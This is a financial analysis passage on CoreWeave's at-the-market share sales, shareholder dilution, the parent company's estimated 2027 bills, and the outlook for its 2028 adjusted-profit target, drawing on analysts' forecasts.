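CoreWeave has set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares gradually at the market price. It receives the proceeds from these sales, less fees, but not when the founders sell their own shares.

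After their fall on 4 December, the shares were at roughly $48. At that price, the programme would raise:

35 million × $48 = about $1.7 billion

That would pay for about 16 days of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Goldman's $64 a share would have brought in $2.2 billion, and the $109 Jane Street paid in April would have brought in $3.8 billion.

CoreWeave's third-quarter loss of $709 million, or $1.27 a share, implies an average of about 558 million shares. Selling the full 35 million would raise the total to about 593 million, so existing shareholders would give up about 6% of the company in exchange for the $1.7 billion.

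If the share price fell, CoreWeave could still use the programme, but it would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount. At $48, it would have to sell 104 million shares to raise $5 billion, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes by about 16%. The founders may be selling at the same time, in which case buyers would have to absorb their shares too.

Dilution could also come from elsewhere. According to a 金融界 headline from early December, Jane Street was betting another $3 billion on CoreWeave. If Jane Street used that money to buy new shares at $48, it would add about 62 million shares, nearly twice as many as the whole programme.

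### Can the parent pay its bills in 2027?

The parent company's bills are the hardest to fund because chip-backed loans generally don't cover them. A rough estimate for 2027 uses analysts' forecast of $46 billion in capital expenditure and Goldman's assumption that loans cover 80% of it. Interest is based on the notes and supplier credit that CoreWeave had in September.

| Parent's bills in 2027 | Estimate |
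| --- | --- |
| Principal on debts outside the chip-backed loans | $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion |
| Interest on notes and suppliers' credit | about $1.9 billion |
| Equipment costs that loans don't cover | about $9.2 billion |
| **Total** | **about $16 billion to $18 billion** |

The $9 billion of prepayments and $5 billion of new money at the parent would cover $14 billion of this. The rest could come from supplier credit and from cash left in the subsidiaries after they pay their own lenders. By this estimate the plan is possible, but CoreWeave may spend some of the $9 billion before 2027, and the estimate leaves out overheads.

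The size of the gap depends heavily on how much lenders will finance. The parent company's bills would fall by $4.6 billion if loans covered 90% of equipment costs, as the new Meta-backed loan does, and rise by the same amount if they covered only 70%, as in August. Either change is almost as large as the total CoreWeave plans to raise at the parent through 2027.

### The aim of an adjusted profit in 2028

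CoreWeave aims to make an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028. In October, Bernstein had forecast that adjusted losses would last until at least 2029. Bernstein expected CoreWeave to lose $6.81 a share in 2027, or about $3.8 billion at the current share count. After the November results, Dina quoted an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

Goldman's forecasts suggest that the target will be hard to meet. They put long-term debt at about $71 billion at the end of 2027. Interest on that debt, at an average rate of 8%, would be $5.7 billion a year. CoreWeave's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies adjusted operating income at an annual rate of at most about $3.5 billion. That income would have to rise by about 60% in little more than a year just to cover interest. This is plausible if the new data centres open on time, since CoreWeave's revenue more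 than doubled in the past year.

CoreWeave's prices matter as much as its growth. According to 卜, Goldman estimated that CoreWeave earned about $10 million a year per megawatt, and thought $13 million was reasonable for new long contracts. In Goldman's example of a five-year contract, $13 million gives a return of 15% a year before financing costs. Goldman estimated that CoreWeave pays 11.8% for its debt and equity together. At $10 million, the return is only 6.3%, so the project loses value. In November, CoreWeave gave a figure of $20 million to $25 million for new long contracts, well above both of these prices, though part of that pays for newer chips.

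CoreWeave would still need to borrow after reaching an adjusted profit, because it has to pay for new chips up front. Goldman expects free cash flow to turn positive only in 2030, about two years after CoreWeave's target date for a profit.
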